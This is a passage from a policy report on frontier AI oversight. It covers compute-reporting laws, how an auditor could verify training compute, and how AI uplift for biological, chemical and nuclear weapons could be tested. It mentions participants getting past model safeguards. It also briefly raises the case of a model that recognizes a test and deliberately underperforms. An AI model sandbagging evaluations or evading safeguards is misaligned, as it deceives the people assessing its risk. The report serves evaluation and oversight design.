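New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to Kodama and Chen, the main differences are a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement for more detailed safety frameworks, so the Act does not seem to add a duty to report compute. The UK has none of these duties because it has no frontier statute.

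The FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill of July 2026, has the same gap at the federal level. Large developers would have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. But the registration statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the bill's transparency report has much the same contents as California's. The government would learn from the registration that a company has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations, but not which model or how far it exceeds that threshold.

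The omission also weakens the bill's ban on false statements, which covers only the subjects a transparency report must include. A developer that volunteered a wrong compute figure in its report would apparently not violate the ban.

The bill's auditors would not fill the gap either. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework, and give the auditor access to all records "reasonably necessary" for that job. The auditor might well see training logs but would have no duty to add up the operations they record. The developer alone decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so a company that puts its largest model at 9 × 10^25 operations, rightly or wrongly, would never have to hire an auditor.

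Three newer federal bills are stronger in other ways. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and a bipartisan group has circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and mentions no explicit duty to report compute in any of them. SAFE comes closest, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, enforce limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on it without figures from the companies. Under MONITOR, a developer would need government approval for each release, and the application form could easily include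 a line for compute.

A California bill, state senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. An independent party would verify the reports. The reports would show how much compute a company puts into research as a whole, but not whether a particular model had crossed 10^26. Total research compute may matter more than the size of any one training run if Kaplan is right about where progress comes from.

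The EU AI Act imposes both kinds of duty. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training compute crosses 10^25 operations. The developer must also state in its technical documentation the model's number of parameters, training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The documentation duty also applies to general-purpose models far below 10^25, except open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Developers give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, and the public does not see it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect information.

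Those powers became enforceable in August 2026. The Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, so the Commission can now demand parameter counts from OpenAI and Google. No American law on frontier models gives the federal government the same right.

### The American attempt of 2023 to 2025

The US government required reporting for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defense. The Act lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial capacity, and makes willful refusal a crime.

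Under the order, companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had. A cluster counted if its machines had fast enough connections and could together perform 10^20 operations a second. That speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% utilization would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The government would therefore have known about both the training runs above the threshold and the sites capable of them.

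The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel reports under the Act. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would notify the department if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

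Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that the order proved such reporting workable for both developers and cloud providers. That seems generous, because the quarterly rule and a companion rule on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers were still only proposals when the order ended. Ansari accepts that nobody tested whether the figures would be accurate and complete if a company had a reason to misreport them. Neither the order nor the proposed quarterly rule set up a scale audit.

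Senators tried once to write parts of this system into statute. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) in December 2024, two weeks before the congressional term ended, and it did not advance. It would have required data centers above the same 10^20 threshold to report to a new office in the Commerce Department. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to record who their foreign customers were, who ultimately owned them, and where they would use the product. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has no comparable reporting duties for data centers.

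### How a scale audit would work

According to Ansari, the US, the EU and the UK all rely on companies' self-reported compute figures, and none has set up an independent technical way to verify them. But most of the records needed for an audit already exist, because companies keep them to manage expensive hardware.

Along with the total compute used to train a model, a developer would need to give the auditor the number of parameters used for each token, the number of training tokens, the type and number of chips, the number format, and the dates of each training stage. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also report how many tokens the model generated. If the model was built from an earlier one, the report would include the earlier model's compute.

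Suppose a company reports that its new model uses 400 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. The company adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP for later training, bringing the total to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 8% below the American threshold.

The chip inventory is a good place for the auditor to start, because it limits how many operations the company could have run. Purchase records, leases and cloud contracts show that the company had 60,000 chips during the 91 days in question, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization, they could have done about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. That is enough for the model the company describes, or for one twice as large.

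The job logs narrow this down, because the software that assigns work to chips records which chips each job used and for how long. In this case the logs show 40,000 chips working on pretraining for 61 days, then 20,000 chips on later training for 30 days. The auditor can calculate the most computation those chips could have done in that time and compare it with the company's figures.

| Stage | Compute | Maximum for the logged chip time | Implied utilization |
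| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, as reported | 8.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 40% |
| Later training, as reported | 8 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Later training, with all generated tokens counted | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 36% |

The pretraining figure looks right, since 40% is a normal utilization. The 15% utilization for later training is suspiciously low. It could be genuine, because chips often run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train on it. But the company may have left out the computation used to generate text. If so, with four tokens generated for every one used in training, as before, the correct figure for this stage is about 1.9 × 10^25. The total is then about 1.03 × 10^26, and the law covers the model.

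The two formulas use different records, so an honest mistake in one set will usually produce an odd utilization rate. A company could still alter both sets to match, which makes records kept by someone else especially valuable. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills should agree with the job logs.

Electricity bills are another outside record. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At that rate, the pretraining run in the example draws about 40 megawatts, or 960,000 kilowatt-hours a day. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. If the site's meter showed only half the expected amount, the run could not have happened as described. Power use can't confirm much more than that. Ansari notes that climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar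 on a meter, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

An auditor who wanted stronger proof could repeat part of the training. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model while they train it. The auditor picks a snapshot at random, trains it briefly on the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next snapshot. This tests whether the recorded training produced the model, using a small fraction of the full run's computation. Three of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a version of this test. The auditor would need access to the company's data and unreleased parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets.

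The closer a model is to a legal threshold, the more accurate the estimate of its compute has to be. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate compute by any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, an error of that size would make no difference under any current law. For the company in the example, adding 30% to 9.2 × 10^25 gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold of 10^26. With the same tolerance, a model with any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 could be on either side of that threshold.

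A sensible rule would require developers to report the margin of error along with the estimate, and would cover any model whose upper estimate exceeds the threshold, even though some of these models would actually be just below it. A developer that objected could pay for a more precise audit.

### What an auditor would miss

Checking the size of a reported run is much easier than checking that the company reported every run. To do the second, the auditor has to account for all of the company's chip time, including experiments, serving customers and idle hours. In the example, suppose the auditor can't explain 10% of the 60,000 chips' time over the quarter. At normal utilization, that is enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly double the European threshold. An audit with a 10% gap could therefore rule out a second model at the American threshold but not at the European one. If American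 lawmakers lower their threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic's draft bill would, auditors will need much more complete records.

The inventory itself may omit chips in a subsidiary's data center, or chips rented from a foreign cloud provider, unless the auditor knows to look for them. The finance team's payment records are probably the best way to find these chips, since computing on this scale costs too much to leave out of the accounts easily.

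Training that involves several companies is harder to check, even when all of them are honest. One company may build on another's open model or train on text that another company's model generated, so each company's logs cover only its own share of the work. An auditor can see the final developer's share but needs the other companies' cooperation to check the rest, and the law has to specify which company reports each share. Companies could also deliberately evade a compute threshold, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the monitoring methods against such attempts.

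### Cloud reports, chip registries and meters inside chips

Several proposals would give auditors evidence from outside the developer. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to working. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs more engineering but no basic research.

| Check | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
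| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough checks | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognizes AI training from usage patterns | Usable now if the provider cooperates | Less accurate when a run spans several providers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Providers would need to coordinate |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

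Cloud providers could start reporting soonest because they already record chip-hours, chip types and network use to bill customers and detect fraud. One proposal that Ansari describes would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, so a provider could send a first warning at 35 million. Software can also help separate training from other work. In one set of tests, it recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

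According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, while California's earlier SB 1047 also had duties for compute providers. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Reports from compute providers would be most useful for checking developers that rent their chips. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so it would be reporting on itself, and an auditor would have to rely more on purchase records and power use.

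A chip registry would deal with incomplete inventories by recording each advanced AI chip when it leaves the factory and tracking it to its owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which include a registry. They consider it technically feasible because so few companies make the parts. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

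Existing chips are harder to register because a registry started now would have to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A 90-day run at 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100 chips, so those 3.36 million chips could in principle support around a hundred such runs at once.

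Sellers' records may not establish where chips are either. In early December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips the company shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress are investigating whether chips reached China through Megaspeed.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about finding hidden data centers. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. However, they write about international agreements, where a whole country might conceal its chips. A domestic reporting law mainly concerns a few well-known companies with very large data centers. An American auditor of those companies needs complete records much more than satellite pictures.

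Meters inside chips would give the most direct evidence, since they would count operations as the chip performs them. In one design, thousands of small security circuits would each track an allowance of authorized computation. Ten thousand would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. Ansari considers this design easier to protect physically, though the whole system would depend on one component. Nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip down.

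These designs would come too late for the bills now before Congress. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the leading chip firms started today, the chips would become widespread in 2032 at the earliest.

A cheaper version could arrive sooner, because H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, memory use and power. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat. They would still be useful with a cooperative developer, because an auditor could compare their readings with job logs, cloud bills and the electricity meter.

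## Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons

Training compute can identify models that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't show what they can do. Testers can't have people try to make a biological weapon, though that would be the most direct way to measure a model's uplift, so they substitute written questions, expert opinion, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work. The more realistic substitutes cost more and take longer, which matters a great deal for a law that requires tests before a model's release.

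### Written questions

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the research organizations SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed. It covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. For each question, the model has to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would get at most about one question in 16 right.

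The baseline is the experts' score of about 22%, which they achieved with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and any resource except AI or their colleagues. AI models passed that level some time ago. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's original 2025 study outscored 94% of expert virologists. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, gives scores of 48% for Opus 4.6 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a score of 58%.

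Scores have barely changed since April, so the test now does little to distinguish leading models. Scores also depend on the software that runs the test. When Anthropic updated that software, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But if a law had set a threshold at 57%, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

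In longer automated tests, the model has to complete a whole design task using software tools. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two such virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. But answers to open-ended tasks are harder to grade. Anthropic plans to retire another automated test because the grader could pass designs that would not work and reject some that might work.

Developers can easily run written tests on every version of a model, but these tests can't show whether an untrained person would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or manage the physical work. Public question sets also leak. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the sets posted in full online, where a developer could have collected them as training data.

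### Expert red-teaming

The red-teamers in biology are specialists, and they also rate the help they get from the model. Anthropic asks them to score uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. They judge uplift against their own sense of what books and colleagues would have supplied. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measures whether the resulting plan could work.

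The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2, which means it provides specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Reviewers considered it very reliable for summarizing research, but they also found optimistic plans, doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and errors by a factor of ten or more. The model readily revised its plans when a user challenged them, but users who did not know enough to object carried the errors forward.

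An expert's rating is therefore weak evidence of what a novice would get from the same model. There is also no comparison group to show how experts would do without the model. The panels are small, too. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September findings, estimates that the red-teaming may have involved fewer than ten experts. It agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, but considers the evidence insufficient for stronger models because it depends too much on a few people's judgment.

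### Planning trials

A comparison group solves part of this problem. In a planning trial, some participants use the model and others use only the internet, and experts in the field score their written plans.

Two early trials found no clear evidence that access to a language model helps. In a RAND study published in January 2024, about a dozen three-person teams planned attacks in fictional scenarios, some with a language model and some without. Graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the PhDs' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

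In 2025 Anthropic got a different result with Claude Opus 4. Small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Zhang and colleagues note that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards, and that earlier uplift studies of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

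Groups that small make it hard to compare one model with the next. In the April 2026 tests, biologists wrote a detailed plan for a demanding virology procedure, and graders counted the critical failures in it. *Section 2* reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in plans written with Mythos Preview and 6.6 in those written with the older Opus 4.6. But plans written with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been a step backward, but more likely the trial was too small to rank models this close together. Anthropic ran a second trial in which people with biology PhDs planned catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had critical shortcomings, although established experts who worked with the model consistently produced largely feasible plans.

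AISI has found larger gains for novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. It also reports that the best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, ran the most detailed public study of novices on written tasks. It had 57 participants and covered eight sets of biology problems, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, each typically did one coding task, either with or without AI. The AI models were from the first half of 2025 and included OpenAI's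 o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The study's headline claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. On the VCT, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. AI helped on every task except a long virology problem, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

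These are large effects, but only ten people answered the written questions. The study provides better evidence of how AI affects performance across many questions than of how its usefulness varies from person to person.

Since September, Anthropic has published results from larger exercises that have no comparison group working without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November results. Teams had 16 hours to complete one of two research scenarios with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. No report to date has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimates suggest that the model saves experts time, but without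 a comparison group they are still opinions about what would have happened without it.

### A laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site has run the largest published trial of hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks used harmless materials but stood in for skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

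The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and those who succeeded tended to do so sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

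The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely, but it very probably helped somewhat. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished.

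The trial left out important parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one workflow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the developers of the models, provided some of the funding. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial, and the funders had no authority over its design.

### Why the results point in different directions

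Both studies of novices used largely the same generation of models, so the difference between a 3.5-fold gain on paper and a gain of perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory must come mainly from what each study measured.

One reason is that an exam score is an average, whereas a laboratory procedure fails if any essential step fails. A model that helps with four steps out of five will raise someone's average score a lot, but that person will still fail the procedure if the fifth step remains too hard. Something like this happened in the Active Site trial. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct no more often than the other group's, because the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the central tasks.

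Another is that experts write the exam questions and include the details that matter, while a novice at a bench may not know which details to mention. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the available help even on written tasks. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture of their work.

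People also learn practical skills more easily from demonstration than from text. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These shifts are a reason to be careful with participants' claims that they could not have done a task without a model.

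The laboratory trial measured what inexperienced people achieved in eight weeks. The written tests may be a better guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist who lacks one specialized piece of knowledge, so the trial does not show that their results are wrong.

If a 2025 model gave novices substantial help with a written task, a stronger model will almost certainly do so too, unless better safeguards stop it, but a finding of little or no help can become outdated with the next model release. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. The models in their trial are now more than a year old.

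Developers have grown less confident that their models are safe without safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI began, as a precaution, to treat its leading models as able to help novices with known biological threats. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September it likewise treated Mythos 5.1 as able to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wanted to make a known weapon. These judgments rest mostly on written tests and expert opinion, and Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concluded in July that the biological evidence was still too thin to support a numerical limit.

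### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and a regulator wants to know whether a model raises that to 25%. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (its "power") and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

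The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the trial has to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 100 people per group, or 200 in total. With ten people in each group, the expected result would be one success without the model and two or three with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

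Smaller effects need far larger trials. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes almost 700 people in each group, because the difference is a third as large and the sample-size formula divides by its square. A law could reduce the number of participants needed by requiring a test only of whether the model helps novices, ignoring the possibility that it makes them worse. The Active Site trial used such a one-sided test, which would cut the first example to about 76 people per group.

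The researchers had almost exactly that many, but they had overestimated the success rates. They planned for 19% of people to complete the central tasks without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Because the true rates were far lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Since even the people who designed the tasks could not work out the right sample size in advance, legislators could not have set it in a statute.

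If a law lets a developer pass whenever a trial finds no statistically significant uplift, smaller and harder trials are easier to pass. Any model would pass a trial in which ten novices attempted an impossible task. A better rule would require the developer to show that the uplift is probably below a stated limit, so that a weak trial counts against the company that ran it.

Money is not the main obstacle for a frontier developer. A trial with 200 people on the Active Site schedule would take about 31,000 hours of participants' time. At an illustrative $25 an hour, their pay would come to $780,000. Even with the laboratory and staff added, the total would be small compared with what these companies spend on computing.

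Time is a much bigger problem. Anthropic released the three versions of its most capable public model on June 9, September 1 and November 9, 2026, about twelve and ten weeks apart. An eight-week trial would take up most of either gap, even without counting the time needed to recruit participants and analyze the results. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and the researchers added them partway through.

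A law that required a full laboratory trial before every release would therefore either greatly slow releases or lead to hurried trials too small to detect whether a model helps. Anthropic already avoids this problem by sometimes skipping uplift trials for models that do not "push the frontier". That is reasonable, but if the law required trials, someone other than the developer would have to confirm that a model qualifies to skip one.

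A more workable rule would require written tests and red-teaming for every release, and a large laboratory trial on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, or sooner if the other tests show a jump in capability. Several developers could share one trial. With a shared comparison group of 100 people, each model would need only about 100 more, so testing four models would take 500 people instead of 800. A developer could also start a trial on an earlier version of the model while training continues. Anthropic already does this for its human tests and uses automated tests to check that the final version is similar.

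### Conditions a mandate would have to fix

Two honest tests of the same model can give very different answers if the conditions differ.

| Condition | Active Site laboratory trial | Scale AI and SecureBio study | Anthropic's planning exercise with Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On | Mostly off |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 16 hours |
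| Participants | Novices, half of them from biological fields | Novices, some with experience of testing AI | PhD-level biologists |
| Help with using AI | Four-hour course | Encouragement to use several models | Each biologist paired with an AI expert |
| Comparison | People using the internet without AI | People using the internet without AI | Specialist teams using the same model |

In the last of these, which took place before the September release, teams had to plan a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of specialists from that of generalist biologists. This is good evidence that AI narrows the gap between them, but a regulator could not learn from any of the results what either group could do without AI.

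**Safeguards.** A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer gets, while a test with them off measures what the model can do, which is roughly what someone could get by stealing it or defeating its protections. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells a single model under two names, with strict protections on Fable and looser ones on Mythos for approved organizations. A law that required a test of "the model" without specifying the safeguards could lead to two accurate but very different reports.

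Safeguards can also change quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier that screens Fable 5's biology requests but didn't change the underlying model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update cut blocked requests by about 85%, mainly to stop the classifier from rejecting harmless ones. Virology and toxicology remained off limits. An earlier test with safeguards off would still have been valid, but one with safeguards on was out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* adds that the system passes blocked requests to a less capable model. A tester who didn't know this could grade the wrong model's answers.

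Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This figure may overstate how easy that was, because it comes from an analysis of what participants wrote and would include anyone who never met a refusal. It also covers only models from early to mid-2025. Testing a model without safeguards can still understate what it knows if refusals score zero. The version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had trained without safeguards sometimes refused or did poor work on a small fraction of biology tasks.

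Models do better with search tools, good instructions and more time to work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* objects that a biological design test gave the human competitors, by its estimate, two to ten times the resources it gave Mythos 5.1. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while the people had two to three hours of well-paid professional time. A mandate could require developers to keep raising the model's budget until its score stops improving, and to publish the score at each budget. This would not catch a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly, so whoever checks the results would still have to look for that.

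The time participants get and the skill they have must fit the threat the law is concerned with. If the task is too hard for them, almost everyone fails with or without the model, as happened with the central tasks at Active Site. If they are experts, they may need no help. To cover someone with a science degree and several months to spare, testers should recruit such people and give them enough time for a reasonable number to succeed. Testers should also train them properly in using AI, since a determined attacker would learn to use it.

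Most trials compare the model with the internet, which now includes AI. Both 2026 studies of novices therefore had to keep the comparison group away from the AI summaries in search engines. Anthropic's April assessment compared its model with the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. A fixed baseline like this becomes more artificial every year, but the alternative of comparing each model with the best one already on sale has a worse flaw. If five releases in a row each made success 1.3 times as likely, each would look like a modest step, even though together they would raise the success rate 3.7-fold.

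## Testing for chemical and nuclear weapons misuse

A misuse test for biology is workable partly because lack of knowledge and skill stops many would-be attackers, and partly because a company can lawfully write the questions. Chemical weapons also depend heavily on ingredients that governments control. Nuclear weapons depend on material that few countries can make, and a company might break the law by writing a realistic test of nuclear knowledge.

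### Chemical weapons and the control of ingredients

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It bans toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), except in amounts that fit permitted purposes such as medicine and industry. It lists specific chemicals in three schedules, roughly by how much legitimate use they have. Members must declare facilities that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and international inspectors, which the biological weapons treaty lacks, check the declarations. Many governments also require licenses to export precursors.

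Because of these controls, a plan that looks complete to a chemist can still fail when a supplier asks who is buying and why. A good chemical test would grade that step separately. Anthropic has a biological test of this kind, which checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did this for 7 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method. The report describes no comparable test for chemical precursors.

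Laboratory trials also face a legal limit. The convention allows members to produce the most tightly controlled chemicals only in small amounts and for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A company would have to use harmless substitutes, as Active Site did in its trial of virus-related skills.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require anyone to test AI models. Member states must make it a crime to help someone build a chemical weapon, and the US and UK have both done so, but the US offense applies only to a person who acts "knowingly". A developer whose model answers a stranger's question would rarely meet that standard.

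### What developers publish about chemistry

Anthropic's published chemical tests consist mostly of expert opinion. For Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic asked specialists in chemical defense to develop scenarios with the model and rate its help on the 0-to-4 scale that the biologists used. Two chemists gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and higher than the biologists' median of 2. Another gave it a 0 and considered it a very weak assistant. The two higher ratings are a reason to test chemistry more thoroughly, but all five automated weapons tests in the same report are biological.

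For Opus 5, two months earlier, Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming. It ran only automated tests, all of them in biology, because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. It still concluded that Opus 5 did not cross its joint threshold for novel "chemical/biological" weapons. For chemical weapons, this conclusion depends on the comparison with Mythos 5 and on the assumption that skill in biology is a fair guide to skill in chemistry. Anthropic also monitors for chemical misuse and uses classifiers to block the most clearly weapons-related content, but these useful protections don't measure what the model knows.

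Chemical and nuclear weapons misuse can reasonably be treated together because the main worry in both cases is a small group with some scientific training, and the same safeguards can screen both kinds of request. Many of the relevant skills also overlap, such as planning a synthesis or troubleshooting a failed experiment.

Grouping chemical with biological weapons works less well at the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in a footnote that this threshold particularly concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Chemicals don't spread from person to person as pathogens can, so an attacker would need vastly more of a chemical to do comparable harm. A realistic chemical weapon seems unlikely to meet that description, so in practice the threshold applies to biological weapons. The lower threshold, for known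 weapons, is the one that matters for chemical weapons.

### Why a company may be unable to write a nuclear test

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either requires large, expensive industrial facilities that are hard to hide, and international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear material in most countries. A model that explained weapon physics perfectly would therefore help a small group much less than someone might expect from reading its answers. It could matter more to a government that already has a nuclear program, or to a group that had stolen material. Novices like those in the biological trials would be the wrong participants for testing either threat.

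The legal problem comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Someone who discloses it with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign country can face up to ten years in prison.

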